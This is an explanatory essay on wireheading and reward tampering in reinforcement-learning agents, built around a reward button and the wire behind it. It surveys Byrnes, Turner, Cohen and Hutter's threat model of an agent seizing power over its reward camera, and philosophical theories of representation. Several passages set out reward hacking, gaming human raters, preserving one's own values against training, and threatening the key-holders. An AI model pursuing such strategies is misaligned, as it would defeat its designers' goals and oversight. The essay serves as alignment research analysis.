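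His argument has the same structure as the trials with recordings. Suppose the two features are "a red button goes down" and "the button on this wall goes down". Rewards from the wall button leave each feature with a weight of 1/2, and unrewarded presses of other red buttons move the general feature's weight to 0 and the specific one's to 1. The change can be quick, since if the image has a weight of 1/3 and the learning rate is 0.2, ten recordings in a row bring that weight below 0.04.

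The correction works only if the agent keeps learning while it acts. Byrnes accuses the commenter of thinking about systems that people train first and deploy afterwards. A system that had stopped learning could watch recordings forever without losing interest. Even in an agent that keeps learning, the correction comes only after the first attempt.

Reward learning does not correct an agent for valuing a substitute that also brings reward, such as the shorted wire. Byrnes considers an agent that builds a second button and connects it to its own reward channel. He would rely on computer security to keep the agent away from its source code and reward channel, but he does not expect that to stop a superintelligent agent.

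### Rats that want the lever

Experiments show that individual rats can respond differently to the same pairing of a cue with food. Meyer, Lovic and colleagues (2012) analysed one such procedure in *Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience*. A lever enters the cage for eight seconds, and food then arrives in a cup. The rat does not have to touch the lever to get the food, but some rats go to the lever and handle it, which researchers call sign-tracking. Others go to the cup and wait there, which researchers call goal-tracking.

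Meyer and colleagues pooled data from 1,878 rats and scored each rat from −1, if it went only to the cup, to +1, if it went only to the lever. The score combined how often the rat went to each place, on how many trials, and how fast. Using cut-offs of −0.5 and +0.5, which they admit are somewhat arbitrary, they classed 35% as sign-trackers, which favored the lever, 30% as goal-trackers, which favored the cup, and 35% as in between. Another 51 rats, used as a comparison group, got the lever and the food at unrelated times and learned neither habit.

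Sign-trackers also seem to want the lever, in that they will work for it. When rats could make the lever appear by poking their noses into a hole, and no food followed, those with higher sign-tracking scores poked more. The correlation was 0.62 in one experiment and 0.64 in another. Yet goal-trackers learned their own response just as fast, so they had evidently learned that the lever predicted food. Meyer and colleagues conclude that a cue can predict reward well without becoming something the animal wants.

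That conclusion complicates any simple prediction about the button. The delta rule weights a feature by how well it predicts reward, with no separate step in which the agent comes to want the feature, but the brain may have such a step. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* describes how the dopamine response moves from the food to the lever in sign-trackers, as temporal-difference learning predicts, but stays with the food in goal-trackers. Byrnes expects value to settle on the visible event just before the reward, which fits sign-trackers much better than goal-trackers.

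Whether a rat sign-tracks or goal-tracks may depend on the lever as well as the rat. *The Origins of Individual Differences in How Learning Is Expressed in Rats* trained 32 rats with two levers and divided them into a sign-tracking and a goal-tracking half for each lever. For a given lever, 26 or 28 of the rats stayed in the same half from one block of training to the next. But in the later block, only 16 were in the same half for both levers, as expected by chance. A rat's response can also change with more training. In *Individual Differences in the Attribution of Incentive Salience*, where the lever signaled alcohol, some rats that would have counted as goal-trackers after 10 sessions had become sign-trackers by the end of 24, and they too would work for the lever.

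A want of this kind might outlast the reward that created it. In *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation*, a study of 48 rats, the animals kept handling the lever after the sugar reward lost its appeal but did not keep up their visits to the cup. *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model of sign-tracking* cites further experiments with the same result but notes that a later one conflicts with it. If the finding holds, a sign-tracker resembles an agent that would still pursue a press that brought no reward. But the lever signals the food without causing it, so it is closer to the image than to the press.

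### Rewarding a step towards the goal

Temporal-difference learning also gives value to the person's hand moving towards the button. One of Byrnes's commenters asked how far back from the reward this would go, and whether the agent might end up valuing things like gaining knowledge in general. Byrnes gives the example of walking upstairs to get a sweater, knowing that he wants the sweater and not the stairs. He thinks some agents that plan with a world model can likewise know that a step is only a means.

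Designers can cause problems if they write the value of a means into the reward function. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) starts with the example of a woman who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. A system that learns a reward function from her choices can easily assign value to the vegetables themselves, even if she eats them only for her health.

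The main example has three states. In the common state the reward is 0, and the agent has only a small chance ε of leaving at each step. When it leaves, it reaches an intermediate state with a reward of −1, where it can stay or move on to the goal. The goal gives a large reward *M*, and the agent then returns to the common state. If *M* is 100 and ε is 1/100, a full cycle lasts 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step.

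Now suppose the learned reward function is correct except that it assigns the intermediate state a reward of *M*/20, which is 5. Under this function, a full cycle earns 105, or about 1.03 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 5 per step. The agent therefore stays there indefinitely and gets a true reward of −1 at every step, the worst possible average. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of confusion between reward and value leads to this outcome if *M* is large enough and ε is small enough.

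They also show how a common method can confuse value with reward. People compare short stretches of behaviour, and the system looks for a reward function that explains their choices, assuming that they judge only the reward within each stretch. If they are really judging where a stretch will lead, and each comparison is between single steps from the same starting point, then with unlimited data the system learns the value function, give or take a constant, instead of the reward function.

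The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues concede that their definition of confusion is probably too strict for real systems. They expect similar trouble wherever the goal is hard to revisit and a valuable step towards it is easy to repeat. For example, in 2018 Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where it had to climb a ladder to get a key. Its learned reward function rewarded it for being near the top, so it stayed on the top rung.

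Suppose the designers in the workshop replaced the person with a reward function learned from the person's choices between video clips. The person would favor clips of a hand approaching the button, because a press usually comes next. The learned function would then reward the approach, and the agent might learn to keep a hand hovering there. With the original button, hovering would earn no reward. The value function assigns 0.81 to the person's decision, but if the next moment brings no reward and no progress, the error is 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.81 = −0.081, and the estimate falls a little with every further moment of delay. The learned function gives a reward at each of those moments, so the estimate never falls.

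## Whether a smarter agent would move from the button to the wire

The commenter who described the agent at three levels of intelligence was arguing that an agent's interest in the button press cannot survive much growth in ability. The argument has four premises:

1. A very simple agent cannot tell a video of a press from a real one, so it values both.
2. A more capable agent can tell them apart and comes to care about the real press.
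3. A still more capable agent understands that a wire runs from the button to its own reward circuit.
4. An agent that understands this wants the current in the wire.

If all four are true, the agent values the button press only within a narrow range of ability. The commenter claimed only that wireheading will be an attractor for any agent that gets its values entirely from its own reinforcement learning, not that every plan must fail.

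### From the video to the press

A very simple agent may use one feature for both real and recorded presses. If half the presses it sees are recordings, which bring no reward, its estimate for that feature stays near 1/2, so it rates the video too high and the real press too low. An agent with a separate feature for each can correct both estimates. To that extent, the commenter is right that ability matters.

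But telling the two apart does not by itself change how much an agent values either one. Byrnes gives the example of a woman who has always liked jazz and is now clinically depressed. She puts some on, doesn't enjoy it, turns it off and probably won't bother again. She knew what jazz was all along, and the disappointment changed how much she valued it. An agent can also recognize a fake and still want it, as an observation-utility agent does when it plays a recording to its camera.

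So to move from the video to the press, the agent needs a concept of each and some experience of one without the other. The commenter treats the move from the press to the wire as the same step. If it is, understanding the wire better gives the agent only the concept. The experience would have to be a reward that came through the wire with no press, which happens only if somebody or something shorts the wire. The agent will come across recordings of buttons without anyone arranging it, but a short that delivers reward usually takes some work to produce.

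### Understanding the wire and wanting it

Everyone in the exchange accepts that a capable agent will understand the wire. The commenter asked whether the agent would still care about the button if it had known during training that buttons often have wires attached, or whether the order in which it learned things mattered. Byrnes replied that he had been assuming this knowledge from the start. He imagined an agent that keeps a drawer of similar buttons in its basement and wires them up all the time for its own projects. If such an agent can value the button press, understanding wires is not the upper limit on how capable an agent can be and still value it.

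Byrnes rejects the last premise, that understanding the wire makes the agent want the current. The agent stores how the reward works in its world model, but it judges the plan to short the wire with its value function, which only past rewards have shaped. Suppose the agent values only button presses and expects one a day for the next hundred days. If it shorts the wire, it expects to lose interest in the button and never earn another press. It therefore scores leaving the wire alone at 100 and shorting it at 0, even though it correctly predicts that shorting it would produce an enormous reward.

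On this view, the agent objects to shorting the wire because that would end what it considers the best thing in the world and would also brainwash it into not minding. Byrnes adds that the agent has no false belief about the wire, so it is not making a mistake that a cleverer agent would correct. He also doubts that it would change its mind on reflection, since people who understand addictive drugs very well can still decline them.

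This reply works only if the current has almost no value of its own. An agent that knew about wires from its first reward may have given the wire signal a share of the credit, and even a small share could matter. Suppose a press is worth 1 to the agent and a pulse of current without a press is worth *w*. Over an hour, the agent could earn *m* presses by honest work or give itself *n* pulses from the shorted wire. If it simply adds up what it values, it prefers the short when

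```
w · n  >  m
```

With one press an hour and one pulse a second, any *w* above 1/3600 is enough to favor the wire. Blocking could keep *w* that low in an agent that experienced many presses before it learned about the wire, but *w* could easily be higher in an agent that always knew about wires. An agent that acts on ideas as they come to mind, as Byrnes thinks people do, instead of adding up repeated events, might find the thought of the wire mildly appealing and do nothing about it. The more thoroughly an agent adds up the consequences of its plans, the closer to zero *w* has to be for it to stay with the button.

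### After the first try

Byrnes accepts that wireheading is an attractor, a state that an agent tends to stay in once it gets there. When the agent shorts the wire, it receives reward, which changes its value function so that it wants to short the wire again. He disagrees with the commenter about whether the agent will get there, because the agent decides whether to try it the first time with a value function that has not yet changed.

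The effect of a single try depends on how fast the agent learns. If the agent starts with all its value on the press and has a learning rate of 0.2, the first short raises the wire signal's weight only to 0.2, but five in a row raise it to 0.67. After the first short the agent still prefers a press, but the wall is now open, so a second short takes almost no effort. An agent that learned as fast as people do from one good restaurant meal could come to prefer shorting the wire after one try.

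The agent could also get its first try by accident. A screwdriver slips while it is putting up a shelf, the wire shorts, and reward arrives with no press. Later presses only partly undo the effect, because they lower both weights equally until the two add up to 1 again. That leaves the press at 0.9 and the wire signal at 0.1. A second accident, followed by more ordinary presses, leaves them at 0.81 and 0.19. In general, after *k* accidents:

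```
w_press  =  0.9^k          w_wire  =  1 − 0.9^k
```

After seven accidents, the agent values the current more than the press. Ordinary operation does not reverse this drift. The commenter's worry is justified here, but it doesn't depend on intelligence, since a dull agent with a faulty wire would drift the same way. A clever agent that valued presses would have a reason to insulate the wire.

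Deliberate exploration is a more serious threat, because many learning algorithms try actions that do not look best in order to find out more. An agent that explores at random will rarely get through a wall. If getting through takes ten particular actions in a row, with ten options at each step, a random sequence of ten actions succeeds on average once in ten billion attempts. An agent that plans its exploration could get through easily, but its value function would then influence what it explores. Byrnes points out that a designer would want an agent to foresee the result of dropping an anvil on its own head, and not try it. The same foresight would let it avoid the wire. A separate reward for curiosity could still lead it to look behind the wall, which is one reason to keep such a reward weak.

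An agent that values button presses is most at risk when it can already reach the wire but cannot yet predict what the wire would do to its values. Once it can predict this, more intelligence helps it keep those values, as long as it places almost no value on the current itself. The commenter instead expected each gain in intelligence to bring the agent closer to the current. Byrnes would be glad to see agents avoid wireheading permanently, but very unhappy if they fixed their values before those values were exactly what the programmers wanted.

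Avoiding the wire also protects an agent's values only under some kinds of training. In a discussion of the same issue, a commenter imagined an agent that likes raspberries and expects a large reward for eating blueberries. Byrnes had in mind training that updates the agent continually as it acts. Eating blueberries would then make the agent want them, so an agent that wanted to keep liking raspberries would avoid blueberries. But training can work more like natural selection, keeping whole agents that score well and discarding the others. The agent should then eat the blueberries, because otherwise training will replace it with an agent that does. Under this second kind of training, an agent in the workshop could short the wire without wanting the current, just to ensure that an agent that valued presses survived.

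### Turner's argument

In "Reward is not the optimization target" (2022), Alex Turner argued more broadly against the last premise. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting the reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting the reward. He expects trained agents to have only a weak, secondary interest in reward.

Turner's argument concerns credit assignment. Suppose someone goes out for pizza with friends, takes a bite, and the taste triggers reward in the brain. Credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite, such as that the shop is nearby or that a slice close to the mouth is there to be eaten. It strengthens a thought about reward only if the person was having one. If they were thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, they would come to care a little more about reward, and Turner agrees that enough of this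 leads towards wireheading.

In another of Turner's examples, a person trains an agent by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can, which strengthens the agent's thoughts about trash. Later the agent learns what the button does and considers pressing it. Turner replaces the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" here to avoid suggesting pleasure. Pressing the button would strengthen the agent's tendency to press it, which is no use to an agent that cares about trash. The agent would even have a reason to refuse, since if it came to care only about the button, it would stop putting trash away. Turner's button plays the same role as the wire in the workshop, because it delivers reward without the event that the agent has learned to care about.

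He therefore expects an agent to settle on something that accompanied reward early in training before it can settle on reward itself. A commenter inferred that an agent's goals would start out malleable and harden once it understood its situation, so only goals simple enough to learn early would last. Getting a button to go down is among the simplest of such goals.

Many researchers would reply that training selects for agents that get high reward, and that the best way to get high reward is to want it. Turner answers that training which selects for reward selects equally for anything that always comes with it. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, training that favours high reward also favours reaching red objects. A commenter countered that the match is rarely perfect in practice. A system trained on human ratings can almost always do slightly better by working out what the rater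 will like than by simply doing the task, so over time training should favour the system that does this. Byrnes replied that other training pressures, such as a penalty on complicated policies, could outweigh a slight difference in reward.

In the workshop, the commenter's point applies to the gap between tidiness and the button press, but not to the gap between the press and the current in the wire. The person sometimes presses the button for a job that only looks finished, so an agent that pursues presses gets a little more reward than one that pursues tidiness, and training pushes the agent towards the press. As long as the wire is sound, training doesn't push the agent on to the current, because an agent that pursued the current in ordinary training would get exactly the same reward as one that pursued presses.

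Turner himself names a condition that favours the current. If an agent trains on many different tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, each task strengthens its own skills only occasionally, while any thoughts about reward gain strength from all of them. The delta rule makes this precise. Suppose *N* different events, each with its own feature, bring reward through the same wire, and the agent notices the wire signal every time. Each update then adds as much to the wire signal as to the event that has just occurred, so the wire signal's weight always equals the weights of all the events put together. When the agent predicts every reward correctly:

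```
w_each event  =  1 / (N + 1)          w_wire  =  N / (N + 1)
```

With a single button, the press and the wire signal have equal weight. With ten different events, the wire signal has a weight of 0.91 and each event has 0.09. Even if the wire is so obscure that the agent learns about it at a quarter of the rate, its weight is still 0.71. The commenter therefore has a better argument from generality, which designers want for its own sake, than from intelligence. A designer could counter it by sending every reward through the same visible button, so that the press would accompany reward as consistently as the current does.

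The argument also holds only if the agent's early thoughts are not about reward. When asked why an agent wouldn't think "if I put the trash away, I will get reward" from the beginning, Turner originally answered that it might just as well think about the walls turning blue. In 2025 he withdrew part of this answer. He had not understood that a language model's earlier training on text would let it think about reward from the start of reinforcement learning, and he now thinks it quite possible that reinforcement learning strengthens such thoughts.

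### Policies and planners

Turner limited the essay to algorithms that train a policy directly, without planning. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each situation. REINFORCE, one of the algorithms he mentions, adjusts the policy after an episode roughly like this:

```
θ  ←  θ + α · R · ∇ log π(the actions taken)
```

θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy, *R* is the total reward, α is the learning rate, and the last term is the direction of change in θ that makes the actions the agent took more probable. The reward only scales this last term, so an action the agent never takes has no effect on the update, however much reward it would have brought.

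Suppose the policy either tidies the workshop, which earns a reward of 1 four times in five, or shorts the wire, which always earns 1. If *q* is the probability of shorting, the average push towards shorting is

```
0.2 · q · (1 − q)
```

At *q* = 1/2 the push is 0.05. At 1/100 it is about 0.002, and at one in a billion it is 0.0000000002. The wire's higher reward therefore has little effect on an agent that rarely touches the wire. But there is no push in the opposite direction, so a long enough training run would still end with the agent shorting the wire.

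Theorems that guarantee a move to the wire assume that the agent tries every action. Turner objects that if they applied in practice, a learning algorithm could force somebody to travel across the world to take cocaine, just because the reward is high. Any real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself, so he thinks designers can learn little about real agents from the theorems.

Planning removes part of this protection, because a planner can discover the short by thinking about it. Several of Turner's critics therefore consider his essay irrelevant to the agents worth worrying about. They argue that those agents will plan with a model of the world, and that an agent that picks actions by their estimated future reward will pursue reward if it is clever enough to estimate it well. Turner expects his main lessons to apply to planners too, though he thinks it may matter how much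 of the agent's computation is search done while choosing an action. Another critic doubts that the type of algorithm determines whether an agent pursues reward, because training a policy directly can produce a network that has learned to plan for reward internally, and training a planner can produce an agent that does not pursue reward.

How the planner scores the futures it imagines matters more. Some planners learn to predict reward and score a plan by the total they predict. If such an agent learns from a wiring diagram that current alone triggers reward, it immediately predicts more reward from shorting the wire and scores that plan higher. Byrnes's agent scores a plan with values that received reward has attached to its parts. Reading a wiring diagram brings no reward, so it doesn't by itself raise the plan's score. The commenter's last premise therefore holds for the planner that predicts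 reward but not for Byrnes's agent, at least in the pure cases. A real value function could fall in between, for instance if the features it had learned to value included "reward will arrive".

### The box and the camera

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne studied the planner that predicts reward in "Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward" (2022). They imagine a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number, and a program passes it to the agent as reward. The designers hope the agent will learn which actions raise the number on the box and so make the world better.

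The agent's reward could equal the number on the box or the number the camera records, and its experience supports both hypotheses equally well. Cohen calls these the distal and the proximal model. In the workshop, the button corresponds to the box and the wire to Cohen's camera, because his camera carries the reward. The workshop's own camera only shows the agent a picture.

The agent can find out which hypothesis is right by holding a card with a different number in front of the lens. It will receive the number on the card, give up the distal model and from then on try to control what the camera sees. Cohen went through the assumptions behind this prediction in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*:

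- The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands that information can be worth paying for.
- It does not start out regarding the distal model as far more plausible than the proximal one.
- Testing the two models is cheap.
- The agent has some way to gain enough power to secure its reward.

The first four are reasons to expect the agent to move from the box to the camera. The last is why Cohen thinks the result would be dangerous. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a shorter account he wrote with Hutter for The Conversation, also assumes that a sufficiently advanced agent would beat people in a direct contest. Such an agent could always use more energy to protect its camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans, and would leave none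 for anyone else.

Cohen treats these as assumptions that can fail. He has designed an agent that does not plan in the way the second one requires. The third fails for a chess program, because "I get reward when I win" is far simpler than the theory that it runs on a computer on Earth and somebody could alter the score. For an agent that already has to understand computers and cameras for its work, the more complicated theory adds little complexity. Cohen's version of the argument from growing intelligence is more specific than the commenter's, because in his version ability matters by making the theory about the camera easy to consider and to test.

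One of the interviewers suggested training the agent with a card in front of the camera and telling it that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the designers would need some signal for this, perhaps a button. The agent could then adopt the theory that its reward equals what the camera sees whenever nobody is pressing that button. This theory fits the new training equally well and is only slightly more complicated. He would like somebody to find out whether enough such complications could make an agent disregard the proximal model.

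### What a test is worth

Suppose the box shows 0.6 and will keep showing it for the remaining 100 steps. The agent loses 0.05 for each step it holds up a card that reads 1. It thinks there is a 99% chance that the box determines its reward and a 1% chance that the camera does.

If it never tests, it expects 100 × 0.6 = 60 under either hypothesis. If it tests on the first step and the camera turns out to matter, it keeps the card up throughout and earns 100 × 0.95 = 95, a gain of 35. If the box turns out to matter, it takes the card down after one step, having lost 0.05. The expected gain from testing is

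```
0.01 × 35  −  0.99 × 0.05  ≈  0.30
```

So the agent tests even though it is almost certain it will find nothing. With 100 steps left, it would test at any probability above about 1 in 700. At a probability of 1%, the test is worthwhile only if at least 15 steps remain. An agent that cared only about its next reward would leave the card alone. An agent that judged each plan by its worst plausible result would also decline, because testing might leave it with 59.95 instead of 60.

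The calculation treats reward as the agent's goal under either hypothesis. Suppose instead that another agent values the number on the box and counts the effort of holding up the card as a loss of 0.05. Holding up the card does not change the number on the box.

| Probability the agent gives to the camera | Gain for an agent that wants reward, whatever determines it | Gain for an agent that values the number on the box |
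|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| 50% | 17.5 | −0.05 |
| 100% | 35 | −0.05 |

The agent that values the box may be just as good at forming hypotheses and just as rational about information. Even if it is certain that the camera determines its reward, it has no reason to hold up the card, because nothing it could learn by doing so would make the box show a higher number. The argument therefore requires more than intelligence. The agent must also treat its past rewards as evidence about what it should pursue, and keep pursuing reward whatever that evidence shows reward to depend on.

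For an agent like Byrnes's, the test would provide information, but it would also deliver a reward of 1 while the box showed 0.6, and that reward would lead the agent to value the card somewhat. An agent that valued the box and understood its own training would therefore have a second reason to decline the test.

It is also unclear where an agent that does want reward would stop. The interviewer asked why it wouldn't go past the camera and edit its own memory, which sounds easier than taking over the world. Cohen answered that an agent that models reward as the camera's number would expect no reward from editing its memory, and that even an agent that believed a particular memory cell was what counted would expect people to shut it down the next day if it only changed that cell. The interviewer still thought the agent might edit its memory first. In the workshop, the same reasoning implies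 that a reward-seeking agent would go past the button, but not that it would stop at the wire.

### Agents built to want reward

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, discuss agents for which this condition holds by construction. Their main example is AIXI, an idealized reward maximizer that Hutter devised and that no computer could run exactly. They argue that such agents would seek arbitrary power to intervene in their own reward. Turner agrees about AIXI, which he says would wirehead forever. He denies that practical reinforcement learning produces agents that approach AIXI as they improve, so he and Cohen disagree mainly about which agents training will produce.

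Even if Cohen is right about that, designers can still remove the motive to interfere. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter describe an agent that still wants reward but eventually learns, correctly, that nothing it does to the outside world will affect how much it gets. Their proof relies on a formal assumption, which they examined empirically. Such an agent has no incentive to act on the outside world, however much it cares about reward. This design would not suit the workshop, where the designers want the agent to bring about something in the world.

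The other possibility is to change how the agent scores its plans. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter call their approach current-RF optimization, with RF standing for reward function. The agent uses its current reward function to score every plan, including any plan to replace that function. According to the longer paper on this work, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), such an agent has no motive to tamper, however capable it becomes.

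An agent of this kind needs a reward function that it can apply to futures it has only imagined, and the workshop doesn't provide one. A button with a wire behind it produces a number after each press, but the agent can't use it to score a plan it hasn't carried out. The designers would have to write a rule that scores a predicted future by whether the button goes down, and specify what counts as the button and as pressing it.

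## Which events count as pressing the button

Suppose reward learning has worked as Byrnes expects, and the agent values the button press. In every press it has experienced, a willing person pushed the same button and the wire was intact. If these conditions change in the workshop, whether the agent still gets what it wants depends on what it counts as a press.

Byrnes encounters this question when he asks what an agent that had seized its button would do with its power, and he finds it hard to say. The agent might force people to press the button over and over, or drug them until they wanted to. It might accept a robot pressing it instead, or build more buttons and connect them to itself.

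The table below lists five cases and four concepts the agent might have learned. In the last three cases, the person acts willingly because they like the work.

| What happens | "This button goes down" | "A person pushes this button" | "A person chooses to reward me" | "Something presses a device connected to my reward" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A robot arm pushes the button | counts | doesn't count | doesn't count | counts |
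| A drugged person pushes the button | counts | counts | doesn't count | counts |
| A person pushes an identical button, also connected to the agent | doesn't count | doesn't count | counts | counts |
| A person taps a touchscreen that has replaced the button | doesn't count | doesn't count | counts | counts |
| A person pushes the old button after someone cuts the wire | counts | counts | counts | doesn't count |

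All four concepts cover every press in the agent's training, and so do many others. Each of the five cases may or may not count as a press, which allows 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and ordinary training rules out none of them.

Byrnes is uncertain because the agent has to apply its value function to these unfamiliar cases before any reward can correct it. The rewards in the five cases match the fourth concept exactly, because reward arrives whenever the device has a working connection. An agent that experienced all five cases would therefore learn to want presses of anything connected to its reward, regardless of who pressed it or why. Most designers would presumably choose the third concept instead, in which a person chooses to reward the agent.

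### The actual wired-up button

In his exchange with the commenter, Byrnes described an agent that considers pressing "the actual wired-up button" the best thing in the world. "Actual" excludes recordings and copies, and "wired-up" makes the button's connection to the reward circuit part of what the agent wants.

Byrnes has reason to include the connection, because he expects other red buttons to lose their appeal once they bring no reward. But the real button differs from those others both in having a wire to the agent's reward and in being a particular object on a particular wall. If the agent represents both facts, the delta rule gives each a weight of 0.5. Suppose someone then installs a second working button. With a learning rate of 0.2, one press of the new button raises the connection's weight to 0.6, and the next press of the old one lowers the weights to 0.58 for the connection and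 0.48 for the particular object. If people keep using both buttons, the connection ends up with all the weight.

An agent with these values still wouldn't value a short circuit alone, since nothing is pressed. But it would repair a cut wire, and it would see no loss in mounting a connected button next to its own hand. The commenter's fear that the agent's attention would gradually shift to the reward is more plausible for this agent than for one that valued the button as an object.

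Byrnes quotes a passage from *Superintelligence* (2014) in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes an AI whose final goal is that a certain red button in a bunker never be pressed. Bostrom remarks that the button could be made of Play-Doh, since the AI cares about the button and not about anything it does. Byrnes considers the passage dated, because researchers now rarely speak of giving an AI a final goal. Reward learning would also work against a Play-Doh version of the workshop button, because an agent that kept learning would find it unrewarding and stop caring about it.

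Bostrom's other idea was to reward the AI with secret numbers, generated before the AI was built, that work as keys to ciphers. A number either fits the cipher or doesn't, so robots and touchscreens don't make it unclear what counts as a token. Byrnes thinks designers could make this idea work with reinforcement learning, perhaps by requiring several people to act together to release each key, but he considers it only marginally better than a button on a wall. Defining the token precisely doesn't restrict how the agent obtains it, and an agent could still threaten the people who hold the keys.

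### Flies, specks and retinas

Philosophers of mind face a similar puzzle about perception. A frog shoots out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving, and a brain state triggers this response. That state might represent a fly, food, a small dark moving thing, or a pattern of light on the frog's retina. These usually occur together around a pond.

Garson's *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* distinguishes two puzzles. The first, the distality problem, is about distance. A chain of causes runs from the fly through the light and the retina to the brain, and the problem is to explain why the brain state represents the fly and not something closer. The second puzzle is which of the object's properties the state represents, such as being a fly or being edible, once we assume that it represents that object. In the workshop, the press and the image differ in their distance from the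 agent, while a willing press and a drugged one differ in their properties. The wire signal complicates the comparison because it lies on a separate chain, between the press and the reward.

On the simplest theory, a state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* illustrates the problem with this theory through the example of a person who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. Since the paper caused the "cat" state, the theory implies that the state represents paper as well as cats, and that the person has made no mistake. Likewise, a video that triggered the agent's concept of a press would count as a press, and nobody could fool the agent.

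Teleological theories use functions to explain how error is possible. A heart pumps blood and also thumps, but only the pumping helped ancestral animals survive, so pumping is its function. A heart that fails to pump is malfunctioning, and a brain state with a function can fail in a similar way.

Fred Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. He tested this on ocean bacteria whose internal magnets steer them down to oxygen-free mud, where they thrive. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths. If the internal magnets have the function of indicating oxygen-free mud, they have misrepresented where it is, but if their function is to indicate magnetic north, they have worked correctly. Dretske saw no way to decide, and concluded that to represent a thing, a creature needs several ways of detecting it and the ability to learn new ones. Garson's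 example is a kangaroo rat that detects rattlesnakes by sight or sound and later learns their smell. Its state can't represent a fixed list of sights, sounds and smells, because the list can always grow. Barry Loewer objected that learning ends at death, when the list is complete. Dretske's condition also seemed to deny that inborn senses represent anything, and he later relaxed it.

Designers could apply Dretske's idea by letting the agent hear the button click and feel the wall shake as well as see the button move. Its concept of a press would then be unlikely to consist of a single camera view. But each of these signs also indicates that current is flowing, so their variety gives the agent no reason to form a concept of the press rather than of the current.

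Ruth Millikan looks instead at whatever uses the state. The frog's prey-catching system uses it to feed the frog. In the past this worked only when food was there, so on her theory the state represents frog food. Paul Pietroski replied with an invented species, the kimu. A mutation lets some of these colour-blind creatures detect red. They enjoy seeing it, so every morning they climb a hill to see something red, which happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the kimu's state represents an absence of snorf, even if no living kimu could recognize a snorf. Pietroski pointed out that if someone planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would run to join them. Millikan accepts the conclusion, and asks how else an animal could represent something as nutritious when nutrition is invisible.

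The workshop agent is in much the same position as the kimu. Its pursuit of presses grew stronger only when current reached the reward circuit. On Millikan's reasoning, its concept of a press might therefore represent current in the wire, even if the agent has never heard of wires. The counterpart of the red flag is a button with its wire cut. An agent that eagerly has someone push that button is behaving as though it wanted the press.

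Karen Neander holds that what a perceptual state represents depends on what the senses can respond to. A frog's eye can't detect nutrition, so on her account the frog's visual state represents something small, dark and moving. It represents that object rather than the light on the retina because the frog responds to the object by responding to the light, and not the reverse. Peter Schulte objected with an imaginary insect that turns red when it eats potassium. If toads evolved to snap at the red insects because they need potassium, they respond to the potassium by responding to the colour, so Neander's rule would make the toad's visual state represent potassium. Yet she holds that such states represent only visible features. Her rule has a similar effect in the workshop. It selects the button press over the image of the press, but the press is itself a means of detecting that a person approved,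 so the rule could select the approval instead.

### The same press in a different light

As a tennis ball flies towards you, its image on your retina grows much larger, but the ball looks about the same size. Psychologists call this perceptual constancy, and Tyler Burge recently persuaded many philosophers that it is important. In *Perceiving the World Outside*, Schulte (2018) used it to repair Neander's theory. A toad's prey-detecting cells respond to a strip one centimetre high whether it is far away and fills 2 degrees of the visual field or close and fills 32 degrees. No single retinal pattern is present every time, so the strip itself seems to be the only thing the cells could represent.

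One could answer that a long list of alternatives, "this pattern or that pattern or that one", is present every time. Schulte therefore adds that a state represents its least disjunctive cause, which rules out such lists, and that it represents the most immediate of the remaining candidates, which selects redness over potassium. Garson finds the rule against lists ad hoc and prefers Dretske's appeal to learning. In *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content* (2022), Schulte replies that Dretske's approach has its own empirical problem and also has trouble with functions that change as the animal learns.

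*Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, by Balthazar, points out that an ability to cope with varied conditions does not help unless the conditions actually varied. If a species evolved under such uniform light that each object always produced the same stimulation, the stimulation was as constant as the object. Balthazar also argues that varied conditions would not be enough, because the physics and chemistry of colour imply that some stimulation near the eye would still be common to all the cases.

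His point about uniform conditions matters in practice because an agent sees nearly the same pixels each time if a fixed camera under one steady lamp films every press. Designers can move the camera, change the lamps and have different people do the pressing, so that no one pattern of pixels accompanies every reward. The agent would still need experience of unrewarded recordings, since somebody could film a press from many angles. None of this variation changes the current in the wire. Even replacing the button with a touchscreen, which changes the press itself, leaves the current as it was, so an agent that came to value whatever stayed most constant would value the wire signal.

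According to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, philosophers generally agree that none of the many proposed solutions to the frog puzzle is convincing. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, argue that theories relying on information alone pick the wrong point in the causal chain as what a state represents. If so, more data about presses may not be enough to give the agent the right concept, since the image and the current carry nearly the same information about when presses happen.

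### Desire as a representation of reward

The frog's state is a perception, and wanting may work differently. David Papineau, who starts from desires, holds that a desire is for the effect that led natural selection to favour it, so a desire that spread because it got people fed is a desire for food. One objection, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that people may not always want what helped their ancestors, since someone can want sex but not babies. The theory also has trouble with desires that nobody has had before, such as to dance round a magnolia tree wearing carrots for horns, because such desires have no history of selection. Papineau can reply that new desires combine concepts which got their content from older ones.

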